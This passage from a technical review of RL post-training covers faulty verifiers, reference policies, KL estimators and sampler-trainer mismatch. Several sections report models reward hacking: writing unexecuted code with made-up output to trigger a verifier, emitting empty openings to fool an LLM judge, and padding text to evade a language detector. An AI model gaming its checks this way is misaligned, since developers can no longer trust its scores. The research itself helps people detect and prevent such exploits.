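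| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the marker rule, the models learned to avoid the format that the verifier couldn't handle and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. GRPO then had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving.

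The two trigger words led to different results because the models associated them with different kinds of response. The models added a polite opening for "Certainly" and still worked through the sum, but for "python" they wrote code that was never run and made up its output.

This also explains how J can be misleading. Suppose 5% of responses contain "python" and are all wrong, and the other 95% are correct a fifth of the time. Only 6% of wrong answers receive a reward, so J is 0.94 and the verifier looks excellent. But a model can learn to write code more easily than it can learn to be correct. Responses with code receive an average reward of 1.0 and the others receive 0.2, so the optimizer favors code. As code becomes more common, the FPR rises and J falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates may drift during training, and a J measured before training does not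 predict that drift.

### Does exploitability matter more than frequency?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues conclude that the pattern of errors, not the overall error rate, determines the outcome. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their review that the harm depends less on an error's rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Their review relies heavily on Egashira and colleagues' experiments, so the two papers are not independent support for the claim.

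The best evidence comes from a variation on the approximate-answer rule. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the accepted range, so the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made strictly fewer errors, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that one-sided errors push the model steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

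In an opposite case, a verifier rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so J was close to zero, but both models recovered after a long delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. The fault changed how both models wrote, but the accuracy curve shows only the delay.

In the same experiments, the frequency of the undeserved reward also mattered. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it. This fits a simple comparison of expected rewards. If code always gives a wrong answer but is rewarded half the time, honest arithmetic earns more on average once its accuracy passes 50%. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses with the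 trigger would earn from a perfect verifier. That can't be the whole explanation, because this measure does not depend on how often the faulty verifier gives the undeserved reward.

How common the trigger is at the start also matters. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, including these four:

| Rewarded phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
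|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer one did little harm, while the more common one led the model to repeat the prompt endlessly. The two phrases may differ in other ways, but the larger set showed the same pattern, in which common phrases linked to wrong answers caused collapse and rare ones died out. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy, and partly on how often the policy writes the phrase.

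Random errors can also do serious damage, depending on the model. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4). In other studies, rewards unrelated to correctness raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, which the theory also doesn't predict. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining.

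The claim is convincing if "how often" means the overall error rate measured before training. A developer who compared verifiers by that rate would have chosen the "python" verifier over one that accepts half of all wrong answers at random, and ended up with a useless model. The claim is too strong if it means that rates don't matter, because the policy has to produce the trigger, and be rewarded for it, often enough to learn the habit.

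### Real verifiers and partial remedies

Evidence from naturally faulty verifiers supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that accepted empty openings as answers. After RL against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, training on math problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed, so whether a policy finds an error in the judge can depend on chance.

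By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no such growth with incomplete tests for Python programs. The tests rewarded some wrong programs throughout, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, but those errors did not become more common. The result fits the claim about exploitability, since the gaps in the tests varied from task to task and no single trick worked everywhere. It fits the theory based on J equally well, because the tests still accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones.

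The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. No study had yet trained agents to measure how faulty verifiers affect them.

When most of a verifier's errors are correct answers it failed to read, developers can have a small language model recheck the answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. But the language model may accept wrong answers that the verifier had rejected, and nobody reported how often this happened.

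Errors that the policy can exploit need a more reliable check during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every other step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier therefore accepted every answer, and nearly all the learning came from the steps with the perfect one.

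## Reference policies that are outdated or do not match the data

The optimizer also receives log-probabilities from the reference policy, which it uses for the KL penalty in RL and the margins in DPO. These log-probabilities can be faulty even if the reward is sound. Developers may keep using a reference after it becomes outdated, load the wrong one, or run DPO with a reference unlike the model that generated the responses in the preference data.

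In most runs the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference. Before the first update, each token should have the same probability under both models, so the KL divergence is zero and the DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

| Fault | At step 0 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right reference, kept too long | KL is zero, as it should be | KL rises and the reward levels off early |
| Wrong reference | KL is above zero, or the DPO loss is not 0.693 | The penalty pulls the policy toward a model that nobody chose |
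| DPO reference unlike the source of the data | The loss is 0.693, as it should be | Some pairs stop contributing while the policy still ranks them wrongly |

### Loading the wrong reference

A training run can use the wrong reference by loading another checkpoint, or by loading the right checkpoint with a different chat template. To save memory, a program can also hold one copy of the weights and switch off the LoRA adapter whenever it needs the reference, as in the experiments of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). This works if the adapter was new when RL began, but if the adapter also contains the changes from SFT, switching it off gives the model from before SFT. A DPO program can compute the reference's log-probabilities once and store them, but if developers then edit the template, the stored values no longer match the tokens used in training.

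Small differences between the policy's and the reference's token probabilities add up over a long response. If the reference's log-probability for each token of the policy's answers is on average 0.1 lower than the policy's, the gap over 500 tokens is 50 nats. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty then subtracts 5 points from the reward at the very start of policy optimization.

A wrong reference can make the DPO loss look better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against using the base model as the reference instead of the SFT checkpoint. SFT has often already made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, and the loss then includes that gain. If SFT raised the log-ratio of preferred to rejected responses by 30 nats and β is 0.1, the DPO loss starts at 0.05 instead of 0.693, and the gradient is about a tenth of its normal size, which leaves little for DPO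 to learn from.

The guide also warns against summing log-probabilities over tokens for one model and averaging them for the other. That mistake is easier to spot because it shows in the initial loss, which is 10 if each token has a log-probability of −1, the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100.

None of these symptoms appears if the policy and the reference use the same wrong checkpoint or template, because the two still match.

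### How a fixed reference stalls training

Suppose a prompt has two kinds of answer and the better one scores Δ points higher. If the policy gives the better answer with probability p, the gradient of the KL-penalized objective with respect to the log-odds of p is

p(1 − p) · [Δ − β · (log-odds of p − log-odds under π_ref)]

The bracketed term starts at Δ, shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference, and reaches zero once the odds of the better answer have grown by a factor of e^(Δ/β). If the better answer starts with a probability of 1% and Δ is 1, training raises that probability to 99.6% when β is 0.1, but only to 7% when β is 0.5. The reward curve then flattens, just as it would if the model had learned all it could.

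Developers can lower β or replace the reference. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried replacement in DPO and two related methods, and called the DPO version TR-DPO. Their soft update mixes the policy's weights into the reference after every step:

π_ref ← α · π_θ + (1 − α) · π_ref

Their hard update copies the policy every τ steps:

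π_ref ← π_θ

Researchers have tried updating the reference policy during DPO training to stop DPO from lowering the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, which shifts probability to responses outside the dataset. The loss becomes nearly flat as the margin between preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference, grows. The researchers suspected that this made the decline hard to reverse. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the margin to zero. With GPT-4 as the judge, these updates raised DPO's win rate by 8.4% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts.

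The best settings for a smaller model were an α between 0.5 and 0.6 or a τ of 512, which produce very different amounts of lag. With α at 0.6, only about 1% of any gap between the reference and the policy remains after five steps, so the policy trains against a copy of itself from a few steps earlier.

ProRL, NVIDIA's method for prolonged training, applied resets in RL with verifiable rewards. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu et al., 2025) describes eight successive runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers copied the current policy into the reference and restarted the optimizer. The training set had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model wrote 16 responses per prompt in most runs, β was 0.0001, and the whole project took about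 16,000 GPU hours.

Scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from better formatting. The original model put its answers in a LaTeX box when the puzzles asked for special tags, so it scored poorly even on simple arithmetic.

*Scaling Up RL* shows an improvement, but its evidence that resetting the reference policy caused it is weaker. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, its scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and after a reset the scores rose again. But every reset also restarted the optimizer, and later runs changed the data, the reward, the number of samples and the context length. The researchers' explanation is that the KL term comes to dominate the loss. With β at 0.0001, though, a penalty of one nat per token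 adds only 0.0001 to the loss, so the KL term would have to become very large to dominate. Restarting the optimizer may have mattered as much as resetting the reference policy, and the paper has no experiment that separates their effects.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, apply a soft update to RL by using a moving average of the policy's past weights as the reference. Combined with a better KL estimator, this raised a 3-billion-parameter search agent's score on HotpotQA, whose questions take several searches to answer, from 29.7% to 45.8%. On olympiad mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 50.8% to 53.9%. Zhang and Ba also show that training is stable when the learning rate times β times the largest curvature of the policy is below 1 + η, where η is the share of the old reference kept at each step. A fixed reference has an η of 1, so the largest stable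 β is somewhat smaller for a faster-moving reference.

### DPO pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

Preference data often comes from people or other models, so the reference policy may assign the preferred response a much lower probability than the rejected one. DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has shifted toward the preferred response relative to the reference, so the loss can be low while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction".

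Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 40 nats lower than for the rejected one, a difference of only 0.2 nats per token over 200 tokens. Training narrows the policy's gap to 10 nats. With β at 0.1, the pair's gradient has now shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05 of its maximum, although the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response. The loss for this pair is 0.05, which is low enough to suggest that training has succeeded.

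Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, consider the extreme case in which the reference gives the desired behavior almost no probability. They argue that DPO's gradient for such a pair vanishes even when the policy assigns both responses equal probability. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that when the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the two log-ratios roughly cancel at first, and the gradient fades only as the policy changes. A normal gradient at the first step therefore doesn't show that the reference suits the data.

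*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues more broadly that DPO matches RLHF only under an assumption that can fail. When it fails, DPO optimizes a different objective, and the loss curve still looks normal. Developers can reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data by first fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did for their summarization and dialogue models, or by having the model itself write both responses in each pair.

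### Behavior that the reference almost never produces

Cha and Cho focus mainly on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The small model tends to keep common behaviors and lose rare ones. Developers who then apply preference training to the small model also use it as the reference, so the penalty for departing from the reference makes the lost behaviors harder to recover.

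In an experiment with mixtures of Gaussian distributions, each cluster of points represented a behavior. The true distribution had eight clusters, a larger model covered six, and a distilled model kept three or four. Samples from the larger model reached the rewarded cluster much more often than samples from the distilled model. In SmolLM2 language models, distilling before preference training gave lower rewards and produced the target behavior less reliably than distilling afterward.

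These experiments don't isolate the reference, because the distilled model was also the starting policy. Cha and Cho note that the penalty for a behavior becomes infinite as its probability under the reference approaches zero, but it grows only logarithmically. With β at 0.1 and a reward advantage of one point, the best policy produces a behavior in 2.2% of its outputs if its probability under the reference is one in a million, and in 0.002% if it is one in a billion. Sampling is the harder limit, because the optimizer can't reinforce a response it never receives, and a run with a million rollouts has about a 0.1% chance of producing the one-in-a-billion behavior once. Training the larger model first or adding examples of the behavior to SFT helps with sampling, but lowering β or resetting the reference doesn't.

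### What resets give up

The closed-form solution shows what happens to the limit on the policy's movement after several resets. Let π_0 be the original reference. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the result is

π_1(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The second round starts from π_1 and uses it as the reference, so its optimum is

π_2(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β)

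After k rounds,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the reward stays the same, k rounds with penalty coefficient β have the same optimum as a single round with β/k. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore allow the same movement as one round with β = 0.1. As the rounds continue, the limit on distance from the original model disappears, because each round's penalty only restricts distance from the latest reference.

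Resets therefore amplify a reward error round by round. In the example of the invented citations, with β at 1:

| Rounds | Flawed share of outputs | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 | 6.4 |

A chart of the KL penalty plots the values in the third column, which never exceed about 0.12 nats and are falling by the time nearly every output contains an invented citation. Developers who reset the reference should keep the original model and measure the distance to it as well.

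The derivation assumes that every round uses the same reward. If developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model at each reset, the exponent becomes the sum of the different rewards divided by β. If the new labels correct an error, its effect on the policy stops growing, but the effect from earlier rounds remains.

### A penalty with the right value and the wrong gradient

A KL penalty can also fail when the reference is good, because programs estimate the penalty from samples. Let w = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) for a response y sampled from the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out what each of the three common estimators does when a program adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

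| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log w | Correct | Zero |
| K2 | (log w)²/2 | Biased | Correct |
| K3 | w − 1 − log w | Correct | That of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), with the two models swapped |

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy also changes which responses are averaged. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and omits this effect from the gradient. With the K1 estimator, the remaining gradient isn't useful. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that the reference's log-probabilities are constants in that gradient, so a different reference would give the same update. The KL chart would still show correct values even though the penalty does nothing.

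K3, the estimator that GRPO made popular, does hold the policy near the reference, but it leads to a different optimum:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is much less protective against a rare error. With β at 0.2, the correct penalty keeps the invented citations to 13% of outputs, while the K3 version allows 80%. (Both figures treat a whole response as a single choice. When a program applies K3 token by token, Tang and Munos show that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.)

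*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares K1 and K3, two estimators of the KL divergence from the reference policy, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Either estimate can be added to the loss or subtracted from the reward. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, and this version was stable and scored best. K3 in the loss was also stable but scored lower. With β, the weight of the KL penalty, set to 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. K1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β, probably because its gradient averages zero but still adds noise. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested.

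Zhang and Ba instead recommend keeping the penalty in the loss and correcting the estimator so that both its value and its gradient are right for each token. Putting the penalty in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token, which they consider unhelpful when the reasoning is long and the reward is reliable. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, so their results don't settle which placement is better for long reasoning. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that when a batch is reused for several updates, even K2's gradient becomes biased once the policy has moved away from the one that produced the samples.

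### Whether to keep the reference fixed

The usual argument for a fixed reference is that it limits the damage from reward errors. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, once with a rule-based answer check and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The table gives true accuracy after training.

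| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and inventing HTML tags. The penalty prevented most of the damage for the larger model. The rule-based check left much less to exploit, and with it the penalty reduced accuracy or made little difference.

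*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that a fixed reference can fail even when the reward is perfect. It measures coverage by the average number of samples needed to get an optimal response. Ordinary policy-gradient training can make coverage much worse while the expected reward rises, because each response influences the update in proportion to its current probability.

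A gradient step can raise the average reward while making the best answer less likely. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 17%, a nearly as good answer scores 0.9 and has 70%, and a worthless one scores 0 and has 13%. The average reward is 0.8. The step raises the best answer's logit in proportion to 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034, and the second answer's in proportion to 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07. The second answer's logit rises about twice as much, and the probability of the best answer falls slightly.

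Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt, exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to find an optimal response. They prove that to get within ε of the highest reward, training must pass through a stage where the average number of samples needed is exponential in 1/√ε, and that recovering takes at least a comparable number of training steps. Any KL penalty toward the base model that is weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to prevent this.

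Resets avoid the problem because each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close to the latest reference and makes the round easy to solve. In the small example, a full round with β at 1 raises the best answer from 17% to 20%, and later rounds raise it further. Huang and colleagues prove that such methods reach a nearly optimal policy, and that the number of samples and steps required depends on the base model's coverage. These guarantees cover a simplified model that learns only a final layer on top of fixed features. The collapse theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that a bad problem exists but not how often real training resembles it.

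The theory is consistent with the argument about reward errors, because it defines an optimal response as one with the highest reward. If a reward model overrates invented citations, the optimal responses contain them, and a guarantee of finding those responses does not protect against the error.

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with the derivation for resets. On Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also raised it by 8 and 16 points for two of the other three models, and barely changed it for the last. TR-DPO made little difference in the same tests. No smaller β used from the start worked as well as resets, though one should have if resets only lowered β. Reducing β on a schedule to match each round helped, but less than resets did.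 When policies scored about the same on the trained reward model, those with resets had higher true scores.

Their explanation is that resets lead the policy to flatter optima, where the reward model is more accurate on its outputs. Similar responses should deserve similar scores, so a narrow peak in the reward is probably an error. After each reset, the gradient jumps and then shrinks as the policy settles in a flatter region, provided that training continues after the reward has leveled off. The next round then starts where the reward is more trustworthy. Gradient regularization is meant to produce the same effect directly, by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. With feedback from GPT-4.1 nano on general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 49.2% for resets.

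The KL estimator may explain part of these results. Ackermann and colleagues put TRL's standard KL estimate in the loss, a practice that Tang and Munos criticize. If the estimate was K3, as is usual with GRPO, k rounds with β are no longer equivalent to one round with β/k. For the invented citations, two rounds with β at 1 would put the flaw in 18% of outputs, and one round with β at 0.5 would put it in 50%. Resets would then beat a lower β even if flatness played no role. Gradient regularization would also have outperformed a weaker form of the KL penalty than the one Shah and colleagues recommend. Ackermann and colleagues also did not tune β in the math experiments.

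Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their flatness argument fails when a reward is wrong over a broad, flat region. For example, if a reward model gives an extra point to any invented citation, however phrased, there is no narrow peak for the method to avoid. Their proof also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas text is made of discrete tokens.

Where a verifier is reliable, some developers drop the KL penalty. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without it, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. ProRL suggests that removing the penalty suits base models, whose style has to change a lot, but that a small penalty still helps a model that already reasons well. In the table of math results, training with the rule-based check worked better without a KL penalty than with one. However, a verifier measures only the answer, so a policy without a reference can change its language,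 tone or safety behavior as long as its answers stay correct.

A fixed reference is the safer default when the reward is unreliable, and resets make sense mainly when developers check or retrain the reward model between rounds. The case for resets or no penalty is much stronger when the reward is reliable. But removing the penalty can cause problems unrelated to the reward. In asynchronous training, where samples come from an outdated copy of the policy, Shah and colleagues found that runs without a penalty could become unstable, while adding K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss kept them stable.

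## Different probabilities from the sampling engine and the trainer

PPO and GRPO need the probability that each token had when the sampling engine chose it. The trainer usually recomputes this probability from the same weights and token IDs, but often gets a different value. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

A single program could both generate responses and train on them, but it would be slow. Generating rollouts took about 70% of the training time in a 32-billion-parameter setup that Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe. Developers therefore generate text with engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which handle many responses at once and produce each one token by token. Training programs such as FSDP and Megatron process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel and compute gradients.

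### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change a sum. BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers use for training, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 and rounds to BF16 after every step. If it starts with 1, each addition rounds back to 1, so the total is 1. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets about 0.006, and adding 1 then rounds up to about 1.0078.

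The order depends on the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation. Sampling engines and trainers use different kernels and split the model across GPUs differently. Even one engine can give different results for the same text, because it chooses kernels partly by batch size, and the batch size changes as responses start and finish.

The difference in probability is tiny for most tokens but large for a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the sampling engine chose "that" after "The problem states", while the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by line breaks. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave 0. They first suspected vLLM, so they changed it to report the probabilities it actually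 sampled from and to compute its last layer more precisely. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a 2026 lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, they reported that the largest gap in a response grew with the response's length and with the difference in how the two programs split the model.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts nearly tie for last place, a rounding error can decide which one processes the token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 math problems in SGLang and then ran the same tokens through Megatron. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different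 expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in Qwen3-8B.

### Old weights are a separate problem

In asynchronous training, the sampling engine keeps generating while the trainer updates the policy, so rollouts come from older weights. This also makes the sampling probabilities differ from the trainer's, but for another reason. If π is the trainer's probability for a token and μ is the sampling engine's, the full importance ratio has two factors:

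π_new / μ_old = (π_new / π_old) · (π_old / μ_old)

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved since the engine sampled the token, and PPO's clipping limits its influence. The second measures how much the engine's and trainer's probabilities differ when their weights are identical. Sending the latest weights to the engine before each batch keeps its weights from lagging behind the trainer's, but the mismatch in probabilities remains. Developers can measure this mismatch alone by running the same tokens through both programs with the same weights, if the weight transfer worked.

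The two factors are harder to separate if the trainer has discarded the old weights. If version 7 of the policy generated a response and the trainer now holds version 10, comparing version 10's probabilities with the ones the engine recorded gives only the product of the two factors. A long response can also span several updates, so its first tokens might come from version 7 and its last from version 9.

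Delay and numerical mismatch may need different remedies. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites a finding by Marek and Ryabinin (2026) that corrections for delay, such as PPO's clipping, fail against numerical mismatch. Four GRPO runs collapsed when Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained Qwen3-14B to use tools. Some used each batch for a single update, so reusing old samples could not have been the only cause.

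### How small gaps add up

Suppose the log-probabilities from the sampling engine and the trainer differ by 0.01 on every token, a probability ratio of about 1.01. If the signs of the differences are random, they typically add up to about 0.01 · √4000, or 0.63, over a 4,000-token response. The two programs' probabilities for the whole response then differ by a factor of about 1.9. If the differences all have the same sign, they add up to 40, and the factor is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

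Real gaps can be larger. If the differences that Ma and colleagues measured were all small and random, their KL values would imply a typical gap of about 0.036 per token for the ordinary model and 0.055 for the mixture-of-experts model. Over 4,000 tokens, these gaps give factors of roughly 10 and 33. (In practice, a few large gaps account for much of the divergence, so these are only rough figures.)

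Importance sampling corrects for such differences by weighting each sample by its importance ratio. For a whole response y, the weight is

ρ(y) = π(y) / μ(y) = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T

where ρ_t is the ratio for token t. Li and Liu (2025) show that the policy gradient is unbiased with this weight. The proof is short: the engine produces y with probability μ(y), which cancels the denominator and leaves the average over the trainer's own distribution.

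However, a product of thousands of ratios can vary enormously. Li and Liu bound its variance by a term of order (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² measures the mismatch at a single token and is roughly the square of a small gap. For 4,000 tokens, the term is about 1.5 with gaps of 0.01, but about 2 × 10^17 with gaps of 0.1. A few responses could then dominate the update. Developers can cap the weight, but the weights of long responses exceed the cap more often. In the example with random gaps of 0.01, the weights of about 14% of 4,000-token responses and 29% of 16,000-token responses would exceed a cap of 2.

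Token-level correction multiplies each token's part of the gradient by that token's ratio alone. These ratios are mostly close to 1, so the variance is much lower, but the correction leaves out the ratios of the other tokens in the response. Suppose the engine starts a response with "First" 60% of the time when the trainer's probability is 50%. The correction fixes the weight of "First", but every later token in those responses still counts 1.2 times as much as it should. Li and Liu show that the resulting bias can grow with the square of the response's length.

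### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues chose token-level correction with a cap, called truncated importance sampling (TIS). They multiply the usual PPO or GRPO gradient for each token by

min(π_old / μ_old, C)

where C is often 2. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the engine gave it 0.2, the weight is 1.5. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.01, the exact weight would be 60, but TIS reduces it to 2. This adds some bias in return for preventing one token from counting as much as 60 others.

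TIS improved training for Qwen2.5-32B on 32 H100 GPUs with the DAPO recipe, a variant of GRPO for mathematics. The benefit depended on the size of the mismatch. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller mismatch, TIS did not reliably help or hurt. Even for the 32-billion-parameter model, the mismatch appeared to matter little on grade-school math.

They also tested simpler alternatives on a small model. An uncapped ratio amplified noise in the gradient. Putting the engine's probability directly into PPO's own ratio can make PPO clip a token before the policy has changed, because the mismatch alone can push the ratio outside the allowed band. Of the methods they compared, only TIS worked consistently.

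TIS also lets developers generate text faster with 8-bit numbers, even though these increase the mismatch. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that 8-bit sampling without TIS reduced accuracy. With TIS, its accuracy matched that of 16-bit sampling with TIS and exceeded that of 16-bit sampling without it. The documentation for the training library verl reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B, where 8-bit sampling made generation 12% to 18% faster.

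In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their own correction, CIS, with existing ones, including IcePop, which ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school math and averaged each model's accuracy on five math benchmarks. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

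| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0 ± 0.2% | 35.8 ± 1.1% | 68.3 ± 0.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 ± 1.2% | 35.5 ± 0.3% | 68.7 ± 0.3% |
| TIS | 31.4 ± 2.5% | 36.0 ± 0.5% | 69.1 ± 0.3% |
| Capped ratio for the whole response | 32.3 ± 0.9% | 36.0 ± 0.2% | 69.0 ± 0.6% |
| IcePop | 34.2 ± 0.6% | 36.7 ± 0.7% | 69.0 ± 0.5% |
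| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3% | 37.2 ± 0.7% | 69.9 ± 0.6% |

TIS improved the average by less than a point in each case, and two of those gains are within the variation between runs. But the uncorrected models did not collapse in this comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether TIS prevents collapse.

CIS changes the cap to suit the token. If p is the trainer's probability for the token, the ratio is exactly

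π_old / μ_old = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. A difference of 1 gives a ratio of 2.5 when p is 0.1, but only 1.02 when p is 0.99. A fixed cap therefore acts mainly on unlikely tokens, even though Yu and colleagues found that the size of ε hardly depended on p. CIS caps e^ε instead, which limits the ratio to 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), or 2.15 for a token with a probability of one half.

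A poorly chosen correction can do more damage than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues lowered TIS's cap from 2 to 1.13, Qwen1.5-MoE's average fell to 8.9%. The average fell to 6.0% when they kept CIS's cap but also raised very small ratios. Ratios above 1 caused 99.96% of the variance, so raising the small ones could not have made training much steadier.

### A training run with no mismatch

These experiments show that corrections can help, but a correction may also make training steadier for reasons other than reducing the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolates the effect of the mismatch by removing it. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose log-probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer bit for bit. VeXact and the trainer use the same model code and the same kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. The paper then compares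 VeXact with vLLM in otherwise identical runs.

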